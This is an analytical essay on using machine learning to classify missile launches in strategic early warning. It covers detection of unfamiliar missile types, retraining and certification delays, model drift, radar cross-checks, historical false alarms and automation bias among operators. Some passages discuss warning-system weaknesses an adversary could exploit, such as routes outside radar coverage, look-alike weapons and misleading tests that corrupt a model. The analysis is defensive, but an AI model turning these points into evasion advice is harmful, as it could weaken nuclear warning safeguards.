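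Garov and Chaudhuri showed that detecting unknown inputs becomes learnable if every unknown input lies more than a fixed distance τ from everything the known classes can produce. The software can then accept any input within τ of a recorded example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known inputs as examples accumulate. Detection is also learnable if the data have a sufficiently smooth distribution.

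In missile warning, whether the assumption about distance holds depends on what foreign engineers design. Physics supports it for a glider that has begun to manoeuvre. It is false for a familiar booster carrying a new weapon, at least until the motors stop. These theorems concern the worst case, so they don't show that practical methods will fail on a typical new missile, but they do mean that a developer cannot establish a detection rate for new types from data on old ones alone.

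### Five hundred false flags for two new missiles

Even a good detector produces mostly false flags when new types are rare. Suppose that two of 10,000 events come from truly new missile types, and that the detector catches 90% of new types but wrongly flags 5% of everything else:

correct flags = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

false flags = 0.05 × 9,998 ≈ 500

Only about one flag in 280 is correct. At 6,500 candidate tracks a month, a crew would receive about 11 false flags a day.

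This hypothetical detector is better than any in the table. If scores are normally distributed, catching 90% of unknowns at a 5% false-flag rate requires an AUROC of about 98%. To produce as many correct flags as false ones, the detector would have to flag only 0.018% of known events while catching 90% of new types, which would require an AUROC of about 99.97%.

Requiring two checks to agree would help. If both had the same error rates and their errors were independent, they would produce about 25 false flags and 1.6 correct ones. But the errors may not be independent, since an odd viewing angle that causes an error in a brightness check may also cause one in a reconstruction check. Pairing the brightness check with a flight-physics check is better because their errors have partly different causes.

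Applying the detector only to tracks that other software has confirmed as launches would help more. If one track in 1,200 comes from a real launch, 10,000 tracks contain about eight real launches, and a 5% false-flag rate on those produces fewer than one false flag on average. The other software might discard a new missile's track before the detector examines it, but that risk is probably small for a large rocket because of its long climb.

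### What an "unknown" result should trigger

Most launches correctly flagged as "unknown" would be harmless. A new space rocket could trigger the flag as easily as a new missile. States also normally test missiles before using them, so even an unfamiliar missile is more likely to be on a test flight than part of an attack.

As a hypothetical example, if the software flagged half of the missiles in an attack and a tenth of ordinary launches as "unknown", a flag would multiply the odds of an attack by five. Odds of one in a million would become five in a million, and the number and direction of launches would matter far more than the flag. An "unknown" result should therefore not raise an alarm by itself. It also should not remove a track from the operator's screen, because the missile may be a type that nobody has seen before.

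It makes sense for a launch report to state separately that a large rocket is burning and that its type is unknown. The first statement can go out at once. There appears to be no public account of whether American warning software can report a type as unknown, or whether commanders would accept a launch report without a type. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction counted a wrong type as a reporting error, which is a reason to allow the type to be left blank.

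The software should also predict the impact point differently when the missile type is unknown. It can calculate a range of outcomes instead of using one known missile's acceleration and burn time. For the fast-burning missile in the earlier example, a range of outcomes that included the true 10,000 kilometres would have kept the continental United States inside the threatened area.

Reporting the nearest known type could also be useful. *SAR Target Recognition with Limited Training Samples in Open Set Conditions* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a radar method that reports which known category an unseen target resembles. "Unknown, closest to the Hwasong-18" gives a crew more information than "unknown", but a hurried reader might mistake it for an identification. The report could also state which check failed, since an unusual burn time and a non-ballistic path suggest different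 weapons.

Shaya recommends passing an image to an analyst when its viewing angle is far from every angle in the library for a candidate class. The viewing geometry of a warning satellite is available immediately, so software could apply a similar rule without a better classifier. But the analyst would have only minutes. In the meantime, the software could point the step-starer at the missile and alert any radar in its path, since neither action requires knowing the missile's type.

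The threshold should depend on who receives the result. Cuellar and colleagues base it on the user's tolerance for risk. A regional commander with troops in the open will order them to shelter whatever the missile's type, so a flag about its type adds little and can be rare. For North America, where the type affects the estimated range and number of warheads, more frequent flags may be justified.

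None of this helps if an adversary builds a new weapon to resemble an old one, because the software will report the old type without flagging anything unusual. A report of a familiar type should therefore still include some probability that the weapon is a new one with the same signature. That probability cannot be derived from the score, so it has to come from intelligence about what the other state is building.

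## Retraining the models and recertifying the software

Reporting a missile as "unknown" is a stopgap. Before the software can name a new missile, analysts must describe it, developers must retrain the model, and officials must approve the result. Public sources describe the approval rules fairly well but give few figures for how long each step takes.

### From first sighting to installation

An update can start with a mistake, a foreign test flight or a piece of intelligence. Under the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes quotes, theatre warning sites had to comment in a daily report on the causes of any known case where they had identified the wrong type of missile. Whatever prompts the update, analysts then write a reference document on the missile.

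Modellers turn that description into simulated launches. Grimes, Green and colleagues (2025) say in *Simulating the Skies* that accrediting a threat model for air and missile defence simulations the usual way often takes numerous iterations over months. They work for a contractor that wants to speed this up with AI, but their estimate is consistent with GAO's findings.

Retraining is probably the quickest step. A signature library is tiny by machine learning standards, so the computing may take only hours. Developers then run regression tests, which check that the new version still handles old recordings correctly. Approval and installation follow.

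| Step | Publicly known duration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the missile | Months, sometimes a year or longer | GAO, on reference documents |
| Accreditation of a threat model | Months | Grimes and colleagues, on defence simulations |
| Retraining | None | |
| Regression tests | None | |
| Approval | About a month for the last stage | One SBIRS sensor, described below |
| Installation | None | |

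These figures can't be added together to get a total, because steps can overlap and work on an urgent missile can be moved ahead of other work. They do suggest that faster computers would save little time.

### Who approves a change

In 2011 J65, a Strategic Command office, certified the infrared satellite data for both the theatre network and the network that warns of attacks on North America. The Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office kept "strict control" of the system's architecture and procedures through operations review boards and configuration control boards. A configuration control board typically records which version runs where and decides whether anyone may change it. Because the two networks share equipment, a change meant to speed up regional warning could also affect strategic warning.

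Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the certification of the second SBIRS sensor in a highly elliptical orbit and its ground systems. About a month after announcing that the Air Force had accepted the sensor, Lockheed Martin announced that Strategic Command had certified it as giving "timely, accurate, and unambiguous warning data". The case is old and involved a new sensor rather than a software update, so it is a weak guide to how long an update would take.

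The United States has since created the Space Force and re-established US Space Command, and some of these duties may have moved. It is also unclear whether the boards would class a retrained model as new software or as a routine data update, since retraining can change how the software identifies a missile's type without changing its code. New software and routine data updates would probably face very different amounts of testing.

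The 2011 arrangements would have allowed engineers to install new software cautiously. Two fixed ground sites could process satellite data at the same time, one as the primary and the other as backup. Engineers could run a new version at the backup site on live data, block its reports and compare its results with the old version's. No public document confirms that they do this.

### FORGE and continuous updates

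FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) is the new ground system for SBIRS and its successors. Space Systems Command, which buys it, lists four parts: a common software framework, the data-processing applications, satellite command and control, and relay ground stations.

FORGE's open design is meant to let the Space Force replace one application without rebuilding the rest, and to let more companies supply applications. Space Operations Command says this allows "continuous integration and delivery of new capabilities". In software engineering, continuous integration means that developers merge and automatically test small changes as they make them, instead of saving them up for a large release.

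The two deliveries so far have been much further apart. The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted the FORGE hardware in April 2024 and the new processing software 17 months later, on 23 September 2025. That software was a first major release, so later updates may come faster. But neither command has published how often it updates the software, or whether each update needs a new operational acceptance. If each does, crews could wait long after developers finish a version before they can use it.

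The September 2025 delivery also included a FORGE workstation for the 26th Intelligence Squadron. If intelligence analysts and warning crews process the same recordings with the same software, analysts could label a new missile's launch in a form that developers can use for training. That could shorten the early steps of retraining, though Space Systems Command does not say this is the workstation's purpose.

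### A stricter rule for launch software

The rules for the software that launches and targets American intercontinental missiles are public and much more detailed. They are in Air Force Global Strike Command's Instruction 13-5206, *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026), which took effect on 22 April and doesn't cover missile warning software.

Any program that commands, controls, targets or retargets these missiles needs nuclear certification, through either a nuclear safety cross-check analysis or independent validation and verification. In a cross-check analysis, an independent contractor examines the program while the developers are still writing it. The contractor looks only for ways the program could contribute to a nuclear safety violation, such as an unauthorised launch or a warhead landing outside the planned target's boundary.

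The Air Force Safety Center then decides whether the design meets the safety criteria, and Air Force Global Strike Command certifies the software for use and orders its deployment. If the software fails, the plan for correcting it must include time and money for another cross-check. The instruction gives a few lead times, such as three weeks' notice to bring in Strategic Command staff, but no duration for the whole process.

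There is a good reason not to apply this process every time a warning model is retrained. The cross-check covers a short list of forbidden outcomes that stays the same from year to year, and an unchanged launch program remains about as safe as it was when it was certified. But a warning model that isn't updated becomes less able to recognise the missiles in use as new types appear, so a very slow approval process could add to the danger. Still, a false warning could influence a decision to launch, which is a strong argument for some independent check. Public documents don't show how independent the testing of warning software is.

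### How fast models age

The best measurements of how detectors age come from computer security. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from later years. The table gives the results for their best-scoring model. The F1 score falls when a detector misses malware or flags harmless apps.

| Apps tested | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
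|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 97% | 2% | 3% |
| 2016–17 | 59% | 51% | 2% |
| 2018–25 | 47% | 64% | 1% |

Judged by false alarms alone, the detector would have seemed to be improving. The scores also declined unevenly, with a partial recovery between 2019 and 2022. On an older collection of apps, the same kind of model fell from 86% to 67% and then stayed level.

Other security software ages quickly too. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the web addresses that malware generates automatically. Models trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but deteriorated within one or two years. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) built streams of network traffic with a marked change halfway through. After the change, an intrusion detection model was right 29% of the time without retraining and 84% of the time with retraining on a fixed schedule.

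Missile warning models probably become outdated more slowly than malware detectors as long as no new missile appears. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, cite a count of about 450,000 new malware samples a day, while states test only a few ballistic missiles a week. But a new missile's first flight can make part of a library outdated at once.

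Developers could measure the rate for themselves. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) recommend dividing a dataset into segments to estimate how fast its value decays and how long a model can stay in use before complete retraining, in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force. For missile warning, that could mean training on launches before 2020 and testing on later ones. The researchers also warn that if only recent data are useful, there are fewer data to train on. This would be a serious problem for a missile that has flown three times in ten years.

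### What retraining can break

A retrained model can be better on average and still fail on a missile that the old one recognised. Ghiani and colleagues call this a negative flip. If an update corrects 5% of cases and introduces errors in another 3%, overall accuracy rises by two points, and that figure doesn't show the new errors. In their experiments on malware detectors, updates caused the detectors to miss up to 3% to 6% of the malware they had previously caught.

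A model is more likely to miss older threats when developers retrain it only on new data. *MADAR* (2025) describes a detector that gets worse at detecting older malware over monthly updates, so an attacker can reuse the old malware. States keep missiles for decades, so software tuned to the latest war could miss a missile that last flew years ago.

Missile warning developers have an advantage because their library is small enough for them to retrain the model on all of it every time. In one of Ghiani and colleagues' tests, retraining on all the data cut negative flips among malware from 3.2% to 1.2%. They also found that penalising the new model for departing from the old one's correct answers roughly halved the flips in many cases, but on one dataset the share of malware detected fell from 85% to 81%.

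Adding new classes did more damage than updating existing ones. When a model was trained on 100 malware families, ten at a time, the worst update turned between about 10% and 19% of earlier correct answers into wrong ones with two of the standard methods. A new missile is also a new class, so the update that crews want most may be the one most likely to cause errors in cases the model used to get right.

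Retraining can also make an old threshold wrong. Suppose it lowers every score by 1 in the earlier one-feature example, where missiles score around 4 and the threshold is 2. The model still ranks every track in the same order, but at the old threshold it misses 16% of missiles instead of 2.3%.

In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) found a severe case of this in a model that had not been retrained. On a replay of 703,000 network connections, the model still ranked attacks above harmless traffic about 85% of the time, but it detected only 8% of the attacks at its fixed threshold. Developers therefore need to check both the ranking and the threshold after every update.

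Rare missiles are the hardest to test. Suppose an update makes the software mistype 10% of launches of one missile. If the test set contains five flights of it, the chance that all five pass is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

With 20 flights the chance falls to 12%, but some missiles have not flown 20 times. The test flights should also be ones the model hasn't trained on, which leaves fewer flights for training. The problem won't show up in an overall score. When Bouke and colleagues withheld whole families of attacks from training, the overall score stayed above 99.8% even though the software detected none of the withheld attacks.

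### The nearest military comparison

The US Army regularly updates the software of a much smaller warning system, the AN/AAR-57, which protects helicopters and other aircraft from shoulder-launched missiles. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Researchers Create New Test Station for Missile Warning System* describes how the Army tests each update before installing it on more than 1,000 units. A test station feeds simulated threats to a real unit's sensors and compares the unit's responses with the correct ones. Researchers had to reverse-engineer some of the 1990s components because the documentation no longer existed.

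The same approach should work for satellite warning. Engineers could replay recorded launches through the whole chain of ground software instead of testing the classifier alone. The comparison is limited, though, because the aircraft system releases countermeasures without waiting for the crew, and a false alarm usually wastes a few flares. The article also doesn't report how long an update takes.

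### How often to update

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) and *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) both treat the timing of updates as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of errors from an outdated model. A simple version of this trade-off can show how approval costs affect the retraining schedule.

Let K be the cost of getting one update approved, and T the number of months between updates. Suppose the monthly loss from errors is zero just after an update and then grows at a steady rate c. It reaches cT just before the next update, so it averages cT/2. The average monthly cost is

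K/T + cT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −K/T² + c/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(2K/c)

With K = 18 and c = 1, in arbitrary units, the best interval between updates is six months and the average cost is 6 a month. If a simpler approval process cuts K to 4.5, the best interval falls to three months and the average cost to 3 a month. The exact interval matters little, since with K = 18, updating every four or nine months raises the average cost by only about 8%.

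If each version is already D months out of date when crews start using it, the average cost rises by cD, whatever the interval between versions. A six-month delay would double the cost in the first example, from 6 to 12. Speeding up approval therefore lowers the average cost even if approval itself is no cheaper.

A long delay can also disrupt the schedule. If approval takes seven months and the boards handle one update at a time, a six-month schedule misses every other slot and becomes annual. In Dasari's simulation, a delay slightly longer than the planned interval halved the number of retrainings.

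### When a new missile appears

The model assumes that losses grow steadily, which suits gradual changes such as the growth in space launches. A new missile adds a sudden loss of, say, L a month until the software can recognise it. An extra update is worthwhile if

L × (months saved) > K

Suppose L is 10 and the next scheduled update is five months away. A special update ready in one month saves four months of losses, or 40, which is well above a K of 18, so it is worth doing. If the update takes four months, it saves only 10, and waiting is better. Event-driven updates therefore depend on fast analysis and approval. In practice, L is hard to estimate because it depends on the chance that a state will use the missile in an attack.

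Software can also raise an alarm to trigger retraining when its data change, but experiments with this approach have had mixed results. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, nearly matched the accuracy of regular retraining with far fewer retrainings. Dasari capped the number of retrainings and found that a fixed schedule worked better than alarms. After an abrupt change, models retrained on a schedule were right 70% of the time, compared with about 61% for either of two alarm methods. One of the alarm methods had used most of its retrainings in response to random noise before the change.

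Dasari's result is a good reason to keep a regular schedule, but it is weaker evidence against special updates for new missiles. His alarms relied on error rates and assumed that the correct label arrived immediately after each prediction, whereas analysts may need months to label a new missile. But analysts can request an update after seeing the missile in a parade or on a test range, and such a sighting is much better evidence than a statistical alarm. A sensible arrangement would combine scheduled updates with special ones that analysts request.

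Dasari also found that the schedule hardly mattered if the model learned from every new example as it arrived. Learning this way would be a poor choice for missile warning, because the software in use would soon differ from the version officials had approved. It would also give an opponent who stages misleading tests a more direct way to influence the model.

Even an urgent update may not improve the model. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, point out that an alarm shows the data have changed, not that the retrained model is better than the old one. In their tests on network intrusions, checking the new model before installing it helped when it had less training data than the old one, but made no difference on average when the two were evenly matched. In 13 replays of real traffic, always installing the new model did no overall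 harm. A model retrained for a missile with only one or two recorded flights has little new data to learn from, so it is a case where checking helps.

### Approving changes in advance

Officials could shorten approval by certifying a limited range of changes in advance. American regulators already allow this for some medical devices that use machine learning. The manufacturer describes the planned changes and the tests they must pass, and can then make those changes without applying again. No public document shows a similar scheme for missile warning.

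A retraining plan might let developers add recordings of known missiles and adjust the expected frequency of each class without changing the sensors, the model's structure or the reporting rules. Each new version would have to pass a fixed set of tests, and crews would need a quick way to return to the previous version.

The tests are hard to design. Suppose a new version must get every one of 1,000 old recordings right that the previous version got right, and that retraining flips each answer with a probability of 0.1%. A version this good has only a 37% chance of passing. Developers could retrain until one version passed, with about a 90% chance of success within five independent attempts, but that version would have passed partly by luck. The plan would therefore have to limit the number of attempts or keep some recordings hidden from the developers.

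Under the ICBM instruction, the squadron that prepares targeting data uses a program without nuclear certification to build the launch facility database, and a nuclear-certified program to verify it. It might help if officials similarly certified the tests for a warning model instead of the whole training process. The analogy is loose, though, because a checker can compare a database with known rules, while a warning model can pass every test and still fail on a launch unlike any in the test set.

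The main weakness of advance approval is that a new missile is the change least likely to fit within its limits. One compromise would be to set the limits by what an update can do. Before full approval, an update could add a new missile type or show crews tracks that the software previously hid, but it could not hide tracks that crews would otherwise see. This would guard against the worst error, a missed launch, but would produce some extra false tracks. That seems reasonable as long as a person still decides what to report, but full approval should follow.

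### A call for tools that keep up

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit issued a call for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", partly to keep threat models current. According to Peck, the software should combine radar, satellite imagery and other sensor data with classified intelligence reports, and produce alerts with confidence scores. It should deliver results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

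The call addresses a bottleneck, since analysing an unfamiliar missile now takes months. Software that draws together the evidence might shorten that work. Grimes and colleagues similarly propose using AI to infer a weapon's missing characteristics from simulations and a few real observations. These inferences would still need checking before they entered a signature library, because otherwise a plausible guess could become a training label.

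Peck's account of the requirements includes no limit on how long the system may take to add a new missile to its models, and no test of whether it still recognises the old ones afterwards. Companies have to show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems, but average accuracy can rise while recognition of a rare missile gets worse. A better trial would withhold one missile type, give the companies a recording of its first flight, and count the days until the updated software recognises the second flight and still recognises all the older types.

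## How far second sensors and human operators make up for model error

However quickly developers retrain a model, a crew may face a missile that the model does not recognise. Radar has to confirm an infrared report, and people make the judgement. These checks can catch many model errors, but only if the radar and the people don't make the same mistake as the model, and only if the track reaches them.

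### When the second sensor reports

Dual phenomenology assumes that whatever causes a false detection by an infrared sensor should not also cause one by a radar. For example, sunlight on a high cloud can look like a missile plume in infrared, but it does not produce an object above the horizon for a radar to detect.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), two US senators' inquiry into that year's false alarms, describes the order in which sensors were expected to detect a Soviet attack. Satellites would detect every launch first. Coastal radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars would pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that planners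 set aside at least five of those minutes for launching a counterstrike, which leaves at most 25 for detection, assessment and the president's decision.

Until a missile should have risen above the horizon, an empty radar screen is no evidence either way. By Bayes' rule, the screen changes the odds of an attack by the factor

p(nothing on radar | attack) / p(nothing on radar | no attack)

Early in the flight, the radar screen would almost certainly be empty whether or not there was an attack, so an empty screen barely changes the odds of one. Later, when any missiles should be in the radar's view, an empty screen divides the odds of an attack by about 20 if the radar detects 95% of the missiles in view.

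Some places also lack a second sensor. Under the 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes quotes, staff rate the infrared and radar systems separately, and each counts as "green" if it covers at least 75% of the threat area. Both systems could therefore be green while a quarter of the threat area has no radar coverage.

Requiring sensors to agree reduces false alarms but makes a missed attack more likely. If two sensors each independently detect 95% of missiles, 99.75% of missiles are detected by at least one sensor, but only about 90% by both. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes this problem in the satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions, where insiders call it "the silent sensor syndrome". Missile warning partly avoids the problem because a satellite detection alone is enough to start an evaluation. It can still occur later, if commanders wait for a radar report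 that arrives too late or not at all.

### One in a million or one in ten thousand

Suppose that each sensor wrongly indicates an attack in one of every 1,000 ambiguous cases. If the errors are independent, both sensors are wrong together in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one case in a million. Now suppose that one case in 10,000 has some feature that fools both. Each sensor still errs once in 1,000 cases overall, but the chance that both are wrong becomes

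0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001

That is about a hundred times higher, although the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each sensor's errors. Halving the errors that the two sensors don't share would reduce the joint rate by less than 1%. Testing the sensors separately would not reveal the problem, and even a joint test would need about 30,000 cases without a joint error to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence.

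A shared library of missile signatures could cause errors in both infrared and radar reports. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the satellites' detections were compared with infrared signatures previously observed from Soviet missiles. Radar crews may also use the intelligence estimate behind such a signature to judge how many warheads to expect. If the estimate is wrong, both reports can support the same wrong conclusion about the missile's type, although the radar would still be measuring a real object's path. Dual phenomenology is therefore a strong check on whether something is coming but a weaker one on what it is, and it cannot show whether an ordinary-looking warhead is nuclear.

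A missile that approaches outside radar coverage avoids the second sensor instead of fooling it. The error rate then returns to that of infrared alone, which is one in 1,000 in this example. An attacker can choose such a route, so the average share of launches that radar covers is a poor guide to the share it would cover in an attack.

Computers can also be a shared cause of error. In 1980, data from most of the radars reached the other command posts only through NORAD. In 1985, GAO found that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. This was a problem if commanders needed a consistent picture, but it also gave some protection against a single software error. If the main and backup sites run the same trained model today, the backup will repeat the main site's mistakes.

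### Alarms with no sensor data behind them

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that it closely matched the all-out attack officers had trained for. Officers who judged the warning by whether its numbers were plausible would therefore have had reason to think it was real.

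Sensor data exposed the error. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House memo, relays the defence secretary Harold Brown's explanation that NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none and the satellites, which were working normally, had detected no launches. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly and noticed discrepancies within a minute. A conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time from the first false data to NORAD's assessment as eight minutes.

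Wright blames a technician who loaded a training tape, but the cause is less certain because Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault.

In June 1980 a faulty chip put random 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Strategic Air Command's display on 3 June showed two missiles, then 200. The Pentagon's display later showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly landed. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers soon concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the counts followed no logical pattern and the command posts had different numbers. Staff at NORAD, which was sending the false data, could not see it on their own screen. Engineers installed a software fix, but it failed to catch the same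 fault three days later.

These cases are the most reassuring evidence that human operators can catch false warnings, but neither was a classification error. No sensor had detected anything, and officers could discover that by looking at the sensor displays. When a model misreads a real signal, a sensor has detected something, so the same check would not reveal the error.

### Alarms from misread signals

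Three other alarms are closer to what distribution shift would cause. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon reported a submarine-launched missile off the coast. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes William Odom, a White House military assistant, who wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Senators Hart and Goldwater attributed the alarm to an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, Odom had written in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) that this explanation looked increasingly unlikely, partly because the software was supposed to tell such objects from missiles. If the senators were right, the software failed to do so. The false report also came from a radar, the type of sensor that is supposed to catch infrared errors.

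In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). A second sensor could only have confirmed that a missile was flying; ruling out an impact in North America required a better estimate of its path. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) warned that false indications of this kind could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

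On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites registered reflected sunlight as five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives three reasons: five missiles were too few for an American first strike, he doubted the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The radar readings were weak evidence at first, because the missiles would not yet have been in the radars' view.

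The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a satellite in a different orbit to watch the same American missile fields from another angle. Both satellites used infrared, but the glare that blinded one would not reach the other at the same moment, so for this particular error a second viewpoint was as useful as a different type of sensor.

### "Too few missiles" is a model too

WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017) reports that Petrov had been trained to expect an all-out attack. If that training was right, he had good reason to think five missiles were too few for a real attack. Suppose that half of false alarms show five missiles or fewer, but only one real attack in 100 begins that way. A count that low then divides the odds of an attack by 50. If a quarter of plausible attacks instead begin with a few missiles aimed at radars or command centres,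 the same count only halves the odds.

An officer's expectation that an attack would be massive was, like the software, based on no examples of a real attack, and it can become outdated in the same way. In 1995, Russian planners already feared that an attack might open with a single missile.

Distrust of a new system has the same limitation, since it helped in 1983 because the system was wrong. A War on the Rocks article describes two American radar operators in Hawaii who detected more than 50 aircraft on the morning of 7 December 1941. They checked their equipment, found no fault and reported the aircraft, but were told the planes were friendly bombers. Minutes later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. A sceptical operator rejects more real warnings as well as more false alarms, much like software with a higher threshold.

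Brown was reassured by how people had handled the 1979 alarm. By June 1980 he considered the computer problems very serious and was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's argument that the outcome might have been worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

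People correctly handled all six alarms described here, counting 3 and 6 June separately, but six cases are too few to show how reliably they do so. Even if the alarms were comparable and independent, six successes would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. A failure at this stage would not by itself have started a war, because other people and procedures stood between the alarm and a launch.

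### How people supervise automation

Falcone and colleagues argue that warning software will be right almost every day because there is no attack, and that this will lead operators to trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. The article includes no measurements from warning crews, but experiments on other tasks have found large effects from this bias.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation while doing other tasks. Those without an automated aid noticed 97% of the important events. Those with a usually reliable aid noticed 59% of the events that the aid missed. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

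Experience helps, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from AI:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Warning crews work in teams and rehearse constantly, so these percentages don't transfer directly to them, but they do suggest that a human check is not independent of the software. If software misses 1% of missiles, an unaided person would miss 3%, and their errors are independent, then 0.03% of missiles get past both. If the person misses 41% of what the software misses, as the students did, 0.41% get past both, which is nearly 14 times as many.

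Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, points out that American Patriot air defence batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were supervising them. Operators can also trust a system too little, and SIPRI (2024), a Stockholm peace research institute, notes that this could lead them to disregard correct data.

Access to the raw sensor data probably matters a great deal. The officers of 1979 and 1980 could compare a processed display with that data. Falcone and colleagues imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to assess a warning and can no longer see the raw data, so if he doubted the software, he would have nothing to check it against.

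### Tracks that nobody sees

The human check also depends on whether a false-track filter flags doubtful tracks or hides them. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 1% of real missiles. If it flags them as doubtful and operators recover 59% of them, the system misses 0.41% of real missiles. If it hides them, the system misses the full 1%, however good the crew is, because operators never see those tracks.

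The 2011 instruction defines a "mission failure" as a valid missile event that an operator did not release, including missed events. This gives managers a reason to count hidden tracks as failures, but they first have to find out that a missile was there.

Radar may later find a missile that the model misses. For an intercontinental missile on an ordinary path, the delay would shorten the warning by several minutes. For a low-flying glider, only two or three minutes of warning might remain, and a regional missile may never come within view of a suitable radar.

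Spot checks would catch few such errors. If a filter hid 80% of 6,500 monthly tracks, reviewers who examined one hidden track in 50 would look at 104 a month, but would have only a 2% chance of seeing any particular missile that the filter had wrongly hidden. Keeping every hidden track and comparing them all with radar records and known launches would be more useful. That could expose a fault in peacetime, though not in time to correct a warning during an attack.

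Managers could also insert simulated missiles to test the filter and the crew together, but the simulated data could pass into the warning system as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two tests on consecutive days in March 1980 in which this happened. Staff recognised both errors immediately. Everyone involved in the second test had received 72 hours' notice. Such notice makes a test safer, but the test then shows little about how a crew would respond to a surprise.

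### Whether machine learning belongs in strategic warning

Supporters of machine learning argue mainly that it saves time and can handle more data. Messmer writes that AI can recognise patterns faster and analyse data more comprehensively than people, which could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. Crews also have more tracks to sort as sensors improve. Overloaded crews make mistakes, so leaving out machine learning also has risks.

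Opponents point to the lack of data from real attacks and the risk that a model will misclassify a new missile. Messmer, who sets out both sides, adds that an operator may lack both the time and the information to challenge a neural network. SIPRI cites experts who think states will probably keep relying on rule-based software for nuclear tasks, because its behaviour is predictable and engineers can trace its decisions.

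Rules make errors easier to explain, but they don't prevent distribution shift. SIPRI acknowledges that rule-based systems need continual updating for new situations. The American and Soviet systems of 1979 to 1983 had no modern machine learning, and they still misread a falling rocket body and reflected sunlight. Whether the software uses rules or machine learning matters less than what it is allowed to do with its output. If a model only ranks tracks or suggests a type, the second sensor and the operator can still correct it. The case for letting it hide tracks or issue an attack assessment is much weaker, because either would remove a check that the supporters themselves rely on.

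Diplomacy has so far addressed the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which comes after attack detection. Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to keep AI out of that decision, but their agreement still allows each country to use AI in the warnings that inform it.

Falcone and colleagues expect machine learning to relieve some of the pressure on warning crews. They also propose letting a president order a delayed response and cancel it if the warning proved false. This would make a classifier's mistakes less dangerous without making the classifier more accurate. But it would work only if the cancellation got through, and they concede that an adversary might send a convincing false warning and then disrupt communications.
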